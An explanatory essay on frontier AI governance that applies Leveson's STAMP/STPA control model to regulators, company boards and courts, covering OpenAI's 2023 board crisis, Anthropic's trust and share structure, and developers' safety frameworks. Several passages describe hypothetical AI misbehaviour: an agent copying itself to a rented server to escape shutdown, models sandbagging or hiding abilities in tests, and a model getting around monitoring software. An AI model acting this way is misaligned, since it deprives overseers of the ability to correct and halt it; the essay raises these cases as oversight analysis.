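# Regulators, company boards and courts as controllers of frontier AI development

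## How can a regulator, a board or a court be a controller of AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They write prose and computer code, and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. Much of what the models do happens inside these companies, where engineers use new models for their own software and experiments, sometimes before the public has access, a practice known as internal deployment.

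Regulators, company boards and courts all have some say over frontier AI development, but none of them normally gives a model instructions. A regulator applies a law to a company, directors meet a few times a year and vote on what executives put in front of them, and a judge decides a dispute. They can still be called controllers in the sense used in safety engineering, where a controller observes the level below it, judges what state that level is in and acts to keep it within safe limits. The level below a board is the executives, so any control the board has over a model reaches it through other people.

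### Losing control

The controllers are there to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, uses a narrower definition. Its 2025 edition describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" (also quoted in Barrett and colleagues). *Exploring Systems-Thinking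 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 edition as an example of work that reserves the term for irrecoverable loss of human oversight.

Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server and engineers need three days to find and delete the copy. This fits the Code's wording, because nobody could shut the copy down during those three days, but not the Report's, because engineers could regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) responded to this spread of meanings by reviewing 130 works, extracting twelve concrete scenarios and grading them by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. The lowest grade, deviation, covers harm too small to count as a national-level event. Bounded loss of control does great damage but people can contain it, though that may take great resources. Strict loss of control is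 permanent and ends in human extinction.

Carlucci and colleagues, in a definition written for internal deployment, say people have lost control once they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. The time limit makes this a difficult test for regulators, boards and courts. A board that meets once a quarter may have every power it needs and still act too late.

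Loss of control is active when the AI system undermines the people in charge of it, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. A regulator contributes to passive loss of control if it no longer reads the reports it receives.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the engineering model, which is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She presented it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and at length in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Engineers had traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, so they tried to prevent accidents with stronger parts, spare parts and barriers between failures. Leveson objects that many accidents happen even though the parts do what their designers intended.

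*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) uses the example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. This had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. As gas built up, an automatic system worked as designed and closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it and the reactor burst, although no protective device had failed before then.

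On this view, safety is a property of the whole system because it depends on how the parts interact. Engineers express it as safety constraints, which are limits the activity must not cross, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident means the controls did not enforce a constraint, and the investigator's job is to find out why.

People enforce many constraints in addition to those enforced by machines, and *Engineering a Safer World* sets out a hierarchy of control typical of a regulated American industry. Legislatures are at the top, followed by regulatory agencies, along with courts, insurers, unions and industry associations, then company management, then project managers, and finally the operators and the physical process. Each level limits the one below it through legislation, regulations, company policy or work instructions. Information has to travel back up as incident reports,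 audits, test results and warnings from staff. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, NASA had data from earlier launches on erosion of the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the shuttle, and engineers had warned about how the seals behaved in the cold. But the people who decided to launch did not know that the second O-ring gave no real backup, because nobody had entered this in the relevant NASA centre's database.

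Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had described much the same hierarchy in 1997, running from government through regulators, company, management and staff down to the hazardous work. Leveson takes from him the point that control can be loose. A higher level may prescribe every step, or it may set an objective and let the level below decide how to meet it.

The model does not require a government regulator. Leveson would rather have company managers take responsibility, because they directly control design and operation, with government stepping in where companies are unwilling or unable. Her example is aviation, where manufacturers do most of the safety work and the Federal Aviation Administration checks that they have done it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes later cast doubt on this arrangement. She also warns that standards can take years to write and may lag behind the technology,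 so she would give responsibility to lower levels, which get information sooner. *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that both options are uncomfortable for AI, because the managers who can move fast enough may not want to, and government is slow.

### Four needs and four mistakes

A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback and a process model, which is its understanding of the thing it controls. A person's process model is what they believe about the situation, which they update through feedback. Controllers act on this model, so even a competent and careful person can give a harmful order if their model is wrong. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators sent a command to a valve and their panel showed that the valve had responded when it had not. Designers had wired the indicator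 to show that power had reached the valve rather than to show the valve's position.

Analysts can find such problems in advance with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a companion method to STAMP. They name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the control structure, and work out how each order in it could be unsafe. They then look for reasons a controller might give an unsafe order.

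Take an invented company whose safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, says that the board must approve each release. The safety constraint is that safeguards must match what the model can actually do. The directors' means of acting is a vote: yes, no, or yes with conditions. Their process model is what they believe about the model and its safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from a safety report that the staff prepare. An unsafe control action by this board can take four forms:

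- The directors give no order when one is needed. They never take up the question, and the release goes ahead.
- They give an order that creates the hazard, by approving a model whose safeguards are too weak.
- They give a sound order at the wrong time, for example a refusal after the model has gone out.
- They keep a sound order in force for the wrong length of time. They limit the model to a few trusted customers, then lift the limit after three quiet months.

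If the safety report is missing, the directors rely on what they knew before, which is probably the report on the previous, weaker model. If a release needs a positive vote, they can still block it by refusing to vote without a report, but if executives may proceed by default unless the board objects, the same refusal allows the release.

A wrong report is worse in one respect, because the directors see no reason to hesitate. The staff may have tested an early version of the model, before further training made it more capable, or the model may have performed below its real ability in the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The directors read the report closely, ask sensible questions and approve. They are in the same position as the operators looking at the valve indicator.

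An accurate report can still reach a board too late. Suppose a report in June shows that a model can get around the company's monitoring software, and the directors immediately refuse to release it. Their vote covers only release to customers, and engineers have been using the model on the company's own code since April. The refusal is correct, but it does nothing about two months of changes to that code.

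Even with good feedback, control can fail. Directors may understand the report and approve anyway because the company needs the revenue; Barrett and colleagues list this kind of dependency among the reasons controllers fail to act. Or the directors may refuse, but their order never reaches the team that runs the servers. An STPA analyst has to check for both failures.

### From the model to the public

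The model is at the bottom of the AI hierarchy, where it is already both a controller and something to be controlled. In the control structure that Carlucci and colleagues draw for a generic developer, an AI coding agent acts on the company's codebase, a software engineer directs the agent, and a safety and security team oversees both and can shut an instance of the agent down. The executives above these teams decide on budgets, schedules and deployment, and the board oversees the executives. The next level up, outside the company, is regulators and courts, followed by the legislators who write the law and then the public, who elect the legislators. The 2026 essay adds that AI can act back on any level above it, a complication that other industries lack.

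The table sets out the four needs for the three upper layers in general terms. Actual powers vary a good deal by company and country.

| | Board | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The company's interests and, in some companies, a stated public purpose | The limits that legislators wrote into law | The law as it applies to the case at hand |
| Means of acting | Approve or refuse plans, set policy, replace the chief executive | Write rules, demand documents, inspect, seek penalties | Order or forbid conduct, award damages, punish, overturn an agency's decision |
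| Process model | What directors believe about the models and safeguards | What officials believe about the companies | What judges or jurors find to be the facts |
| Feedback | Briefings and reports from executives | Company filings, incident reports, inspections, whistleblowers | Evidence and argument from the parties |

Boards and regulators get much of their feedback from the people they are supposed to control. That feedback can be sparse, as it was at Shell's Moerdijk plant. The Dutch authorities had limited resources and left operators of hazardous plants to identify their own shortcomings. According to Leveson, officials at the annual inspections checked that the company had the right written procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them. They did not notice, or did not react to, Shell's departures from its own safety management system. An AI regulator that receives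 a safety framework but cannot observe the work behind it would be in much the same position.

A regulator can open an inquiry and a board can call for a briefing, but a court has to wait until someone sues or prosecutes. It then decides the dispute the parties bring, using the evidence they present. By then the harm has usually happened, although a judge can sometimes forbid conduct before it causes harm. As a controller, a court has strong means of acting but no feedback of its own between cases. *Engineering a Safer World* treats the legal system as something of a fallback, which people tend to use when no regulator has authority and the public has no other way to make managers care about safety. The threat of litigation can still constrain a company that nobody has sued, provided its managers think a suit is likely and would be expensive.

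Courts can also bind regulators and boards. A judge can set aside a regulator's rule because the agency exceeded its powers, or hold directors liable for neglecting their duties. Placing courts on the same level as regulators is therefore misleading, because they sometimes act on the developer directly and sometimes decide whether another controller may act on it at all. Those decisions can either loosen or tighten safety constraints.

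### Applying the model to AI

Researchers have started to use Leveson's methods on AI, mostly at the lower end of the hierarchy. Barrett and colleagues aim to catalogue the ways a person supervising an AI system can lose control of it. They place regulatory and legal systems above the organisation in their general picture, but analyse in detail only a simple loop of human controller and AI system in operation.

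The upper layers still appear in the paper as causes of problems lower down. In one scenario, a company lacks adequate safety constraints because regulators supplied none, or supplied ones too vague to put into practice. In another, officials relax a rule after a period without accidents, taking this as proof that the rule was unnecessary when it may have been luck. These are unsafe control actions by a government, and the paper describes them convincingly enough. But it does not trace what the officials believed or which reports they lacked, which would require giving the regulator its own control loop.

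Carlucci and colleagues, in a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, come closer to the upper layers. They pieced together a generic developer's control structure from published safety frameworks, model documentation and enacted law, then checked whether each order in it had a feedback channel and a named person or body responsible for giving it. They found fairly full public information on technical enforcement, such as access controls and monitoring, but little on who sets and maintains the policies.

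Four actions had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries of it, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. California law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so one would expect an outsider to be able to check them. The paper also finds a named official who can widen deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit is complete, but none who can narrow it. This last finding looks overstated, because a table in the paper's appendix names an executive responsible for safety decisions, including restricting the scope of deployment. The finding that an emergency pause has no named owner is better supported.

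The paper states explicitly that the companies may have such people without disclosing them. An engineer inside a developer may know exactly whom to call, but a regulator with only the published documents does not, and so cannot tell whether anyone would give the order to stop.

The same paper describes a stop order that comes too late. By the time the safety team decides to shut down an agent, it has already produced its harmful output, either because the company took too long to decide or because the warning sat in a queue. Human review of flagged activity can come about 30 minutes after the event, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. A board or an agency would act even later, because it would hear from the safety team only afterwards.

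The same outcome can also come about more slowly. The company's leadership and safety staff set the policies that govern the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitors. When these policies slacken under pressure to get work done, four safeguards that were supposed to back one another up weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues note that a published framework would not reveal this, because its text would stay the same. They suggest that regulators ask for regularly updated figures, such as the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would see the full data under confidentiality. The hazards they identify remain candidates, since they had no operational data and used language models to help generate and sort scenarios. They also accept that other analysts might draw the structure differently.

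### The objection from superintelligence

All of these methods assume that some arrangement of controllers could work. A sceptic may doubt that any arrangement could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the sceptic is right, carefully diagramming such an arrangement is at best a distraction.

Barrett and colleagues raise this objection. They answer partly that weaker intelligences do sometimes control stronger ones: a chief executive directs thousands of people who collectively have far more knowledge and ability than she does. They concede that AI may differ in speed, in how hard it pushes towards its objectives and in how widely it can deceive, and they leave open whether their framework extends to such systems. They also argue that the analysis would be worth doing even if control were impossible, because it could show designers that the system they are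 considering is uncontrollable and should not be built.

The second answer seems stronger, and it gives the upper layers a substantial role. People decide whether to train a model, so a board, regulator or court that forbids a training run has to make a company comply, which is a familiar kind of task. However, it has to learn in time that the run should be forbidden. The evidence would come from earlier, weaker models, through the same reports and tests as before, and the paper's list of faulty process models includes a controller who underrates a system because it hid its abilities during testing. The paper also acknowledges that no hazard analysis can guarantee that it has found every path to loss of control.

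## Can a company's board stop a dangerous model?

A company's board has more direct authority over a developer than regulators or courts do. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic as corporations, places a company's business under the direction of its board, and executives have the powers the directors delegate to them. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, set the release policy, refuse to fund a training run, or require that a decision get their approval first.

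A board can order a model stopped only if a majority of directors vote for it at a meeting or all of them agree in writing. A board that already agrees can act quickly, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive over a video call. But to stop a misbehaving agent within minutes, a board would have to give the order in advance, for instance through a standing policy that requires a named safety officer to shut the agent down without asking anyone.

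### What Delaware law asks of directors

The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark International, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to a federal charge over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The affair cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for not having noticed. William Allen, the judge who approved the settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He also wrote that they would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and he called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

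Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his view in 2006. It held that directors breach the duty if they fail to install any reporting system, or if they install one and then consciously ignore its reports. The court treated both as disloyalty rather than carelessness. A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

Shareholder suits accusing boards of failing in their oversight nearly always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it had on sale and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which showed no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must pass on bad test results. Managers had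 been receiving such results for years. Blue Bell replied that it had followed the food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead. It did not accept that following the regulations amounted to oversight by the board, since food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

No court has applied *Marchand* to a frontier developer, but the analogy is fairly close for a company that sells little except access to its models. The duty makes a board set up what a control-structure analysis would call a feedback channel, so the directors of such a company would be wise to have a safety committee, a fixed schedule for hearing from the safety staff and a rule about which test results reach them at once.

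Directors largely decide for themselves how to respond to the feedback. If they read an alarming report, discuss it honestly and approve the release anyway, Delaware's business judgment rule normally protects them, provided they do not knowingly break the law. Judges have also been reluctant to apply *Caremark* where a company took a terrible but lawful risk. In 2009 a judge rejected such a claim over Citigroup's subprime mortgage losses. The *Caremark* duty is therefore stronger where a statute already requires the company to take safety measures. Aviation law imposed such requirements on Boeing, and in 2021 a judge let a claim against its directors proceed. Even if a suit succeeds, the result is a payment to the company, usually years after the harm.

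### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. This form widens what their directors may consider, but does not necessarily oblige them to be more careful. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

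The statute does not say how much weight each interest gets. A decision by informed directors with no personal stake in it stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The law would probably allow a board to delay a profitable model for a year, or to release a risky one on the ground that the company needs revenue to pursue its mission.

Delaware lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance competing interests, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue under this provision, however badly the directors weighed her interests. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would make the threshold much easier to meet. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2% of the company would be worth about $30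 billion, whereas many ordinary investment funds could hold $2 million in shares. But these investors may be more inclined to sue over lost profit than over reduced safety.

A company can also give up the status. xAI, then a Nevada company with a similar form, did so in 2024, but CNBC did not report the change until the following year.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, and nobody seriously disputed their power to do so. The four said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

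Sam Altman returned to OpenAI five days after the board dismissed him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists and from the staff, who held valuable equity in the company. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. None of these people had a vote on the board, but they could strip the company of its researchers, leaving the board in control of little more than rented computers. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal then left the board.

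The episode tested whether a board could remove a chief executive, which is harder than delaying a model. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If the directors had ordered a three-month delay to one product and published their reasons, the staff might well have complained but stayed. Instead the directors gave almost no explanation, and employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them didn't know.

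The board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, nobody had asked them to approve the release, and they had no chance to block it.

### What the attorneys general required

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation and the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares. According to Fortune (2026), the Foundation controls the company mainly by appointing all of its directors and through its Safety and Security Committee, which can veto safety-related decisions.

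The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied first, because state attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity gives away its assets or abandons its purpose. They used this leverage to obtain terms that company law would not have supplied. On questions of safety and security, where weighing the mission against shareholders' financial interests would be most dangerous, the company's directors must consider only the mission.

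The terms also allow the committee to require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore act because it considers the safety framework too lax for a particular model, without showing that anyone breached the framework. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

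On paper this is probably the clearest power to stop a model that any frontier developer's directors have, but it has two weaknesses. First, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so the board was mostly supervising itself. The attorneys general asked for at least two Foundation directors from outside the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange it. Second, the committee reviews development as well as deployment, but the strongest order the terms spell out is a halt to release, which does not cover training or internal deployment.

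One critic, who wrote a Harvard Law paper on such arrangements, told Fortune that those in charge are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". This seems too strong, because two state attorneys general can now hold the company to written terms, which nobody could do in 2023. But he is right that they cannot make the committee use its veto.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

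Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before these events and built a different structure, which they have since changed to prepare for a stock-market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, proposes five classes of shares, which Financial Express sets out:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total |
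| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; normally no other vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, apart from legal exceptions |

General votes are those put to shareholders as a body, such as resolutions at the annual meeting. The F share gives the seven founders more control over these votes than their ownership stakes would. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The other six founders each hold nearly the same amount, so the seven together own roughly 14% of the company. The founders keep their 50.1% of general votes even if Anthropic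 sells more A shares to the public.

The board is to have seven seats. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the trust elects four directors. The F and A shares, voting together, elect the other three, who are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president) and one person still to be named. Since the F share has 50.1% of that vote, the founders choose all three.

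The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who elect their own successors. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can dismiss the chief executive only by choosing directors who will do it (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Under the charter in force shortly before the filing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

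The trust must also use its power to elect a majority of the board for that power to matter. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, as loops points out, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for those five months, the trust's directors could not have imposed a delay on him if the other two shareholder-elected directors had sided with him.

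The board has a safety and risk committee, which Blue Bell's board lacked. The Standard names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry where products wait years for safety evidence, but neither man is an AI specialist.

### When the trust can be overruled

People have doubted the trust's independence for some time. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the present structure, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a follow-up based on the charter, confirmed that a large enough stockholder vote could change the provisions on the trust.

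By autumn 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. One clause allowed the T share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any way of dissolving the trust would therefore have to be in the agreement that set it up. In early October that agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors.

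Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes from a close reading of Anthropic's October prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together, but neither group can do so alone. The employees' votes come from the E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity.

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that behaves suspiciously in tests. All seven board seats are filled, the four directors elected by the trust want to hold the model back, and the founders want to release it. The board votes four to three for a delay. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them, because the F share does not count in electing or removing the trust's directors. If one of the four wavers on the delay, the trustees can replace her. The trust therefore prevails unless the founders persuade the employees.

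That means Anthropic's staff would decide the dispute that matters most for safety. They might support the trust, since many of them joined a company known for its caution. But founders they know would be asking them to vote against trustees they may never have met, and the delay at issue could reduce the value of their own shares. In 2023 OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice and backed their chief executive almost unanimously. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. Anthropic's formal rules are different, but they don't stop researchers from resigning.

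If instead the founders want to hold a model back and the trust's directors want to release it, the founders lose the same vote, four to three. But they still run the company, and the board would have to dismiss them to release the model, so it would probably stay unreleased. Executives can stop a model without the board, so a board's power to stop one matters mainly when the executives want to proceed.

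The founders outvote public investors in every general vote, and public investors have no say over the trust's directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's own warning that these investors cannot change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote". They can sell their shares, or sue under the lenient balancing test. Their votes would matter if the founders tied. Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four can direct the F share, but if one founder left, the other six could split evenly. Popular AI reports that the F share's votes would then generally follow those of the A shares, so investors as a whole would decide.

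The founders' control starts to lapse once two or fewer of them, or their chosen successors, remain. After that the trust would be the strongest body in the company. Mowshowitz expects this to happen long after the decisions that matter. He also thinks the trust looks suited to good governance in general rather than to AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds lend some support to that view, since they include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

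### Founders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The other large developers have no body like the trust. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but holds about three-fifths of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, through the same kind of shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, recently sold shares to the public in an offering that concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. SpaceX is a Texas company, so *Caremark* and *Marchand* do not bind its directors.

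The directors of these companies have the usual legal powers, and a majority of Meta's board could vote to postpone a model. But Zuckerberg could replace those directors at the next election, so they will probably oppose him only on the issues they consider most important. Alphabet's board has slightly more freedom to act because the two founders would have to agree with each other to replace directors, and neither is chief executive.

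Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors to protect the paper's independence. The T share is closer to the Times arrangement, while the F share resembles Zuckerberg's stock, except that seven people share it and control only a minority of the board's seats with it. If Anthropic's directors stopped a model, the chief executive could not simply vote them out. The same is true at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the board.

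### Has a board stopped a model?

No public record appears to show a board or board committee, as distinct from management, stopping or delaying a frontier model in 2026. Developers held back models and paused some of their work that year, but they presented these as company decisions made by management. Anthropic's prospectus lists restraint among the company's merits, including the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and the choice not to build image and video generators. It does not attribute either decision to a board vote.

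This is weak evidence that boards did nothing. Directors meet in private, and their minutes rarely become public unless somebody sues. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether his committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. A chief executive who expects the committee to refuse may also withdraw the model first, and outsiders would see only management's decision.

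Outsiders cannot check whether a board's power to stop a dangerous model works. In the only thoroughly documented case of directors using their full authority against a frontier developer's management, at OpenAI in November 2023, the directors lost. OpenAI and Anthropic could make the power easier to check, with little effort, by stating for each major release whether the responsible committee reviewed it and whether it asked for changes. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement, provides for board committees at the companies that signed it, but outsiders will learn little from it unless those committees report similar information.

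### Should boards be insulated?

People who design structures like the trust reason that investors who can replace directors will tend to replace the cautious ones, because a delay hurts revenue immediately and nobody sees the accident it prevents. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests over any period. A conventional board could make the same decisions, but an activist fund could then campaign against it.

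Anthropic's board will face considerable financial pressure if it wants to withhold a model. The company has promised to pay for about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, and it cannot cancel most of these contracts. Two of the suppliers, Google and Amazon, hold N shares with practically no votes, but Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in November 2023 didn't come from voting rights either. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to Financial Express's summary of the prospectus. If the board withheld a model, the company would still owe its suppliers the same money and would have less coming in. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to wait for some time.

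The case against insulating directors is that it protects careless ones as well as careful ones. The Harvard paper, which calls such directors guardians, argues that the failed dismissal of Altman by OpenAI's guardians in 2023 damaged the mission they were there to protect, because he stayed while the directors who cared about safety and leading safety researchers left. One of those researchers, Jan Leike, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It is hard to know how much of this the failed dismissal caused, since commercial pressure was growing anyway, but the directors clearly did not want this outcome.

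Shareholders are sometimes more cautious than a company's management. For years, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted them, and Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority let him ignore them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. If investors had been able to win a vote, Meta might have acted sooner.

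Both arguments are more persuasive for some kinds of insulation than others. A board that investors cannot remove may be freer to stop a dangerous model, but not if the chief executive controls it, as founder shares like Meta's allow, whatever the other shareholders think. Anthropic has some of both kinds of insulation, since investors can neither remove its trust nor outvote its founders. The trust is easier to defend on safety grounds, but its trustees choose their own successors, and the humanity they are supposed to serve cannot vote them out or sue them. OpenAI's arrangement at least gives two elected attorneys general written terms to enforce.

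## Do the companies' own safety commitments bind them?

At the large developers, a board committee reviewing a release usually judges it against the company's own safety framework, which management writes and can propose changes to. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

### From threshold to decision

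OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

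OpenAI staff test a model with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, which can ask for more evidence before judging whether the model has crossed the threshold.

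A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

The advisory group recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If several developers adopted this clause, the least careful company in the industry would largely determine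 how far the others could lower their safeguards.

The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have the same basic parts:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical levels in three areas | Levels for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, among others | "Critical capability levels", including for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
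| Test | Automated tests, then expert study if needed | Company evaluations, summarised in periodic risk reports | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
| Safeguards | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Measures Anthropic will take alone, listed apart from those it recommends to the whole industry | Security measures and a written safety argument before release, and in some cases before large internal use |
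| Who decides | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
| Exceptions and revision | Weaker safeguards allowed if a rival has weaker ones | No general pledge to pause; the board approves changes | Google may revise the text, and notes that safeguards do less good if other developers don't adopt them |

In all three companies, the developer's own staff decide whether the safeguards suffice, and they have a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from when this version came out, objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment". This is fair for the High level, but the instruction to halt at Critical is much more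 definite.

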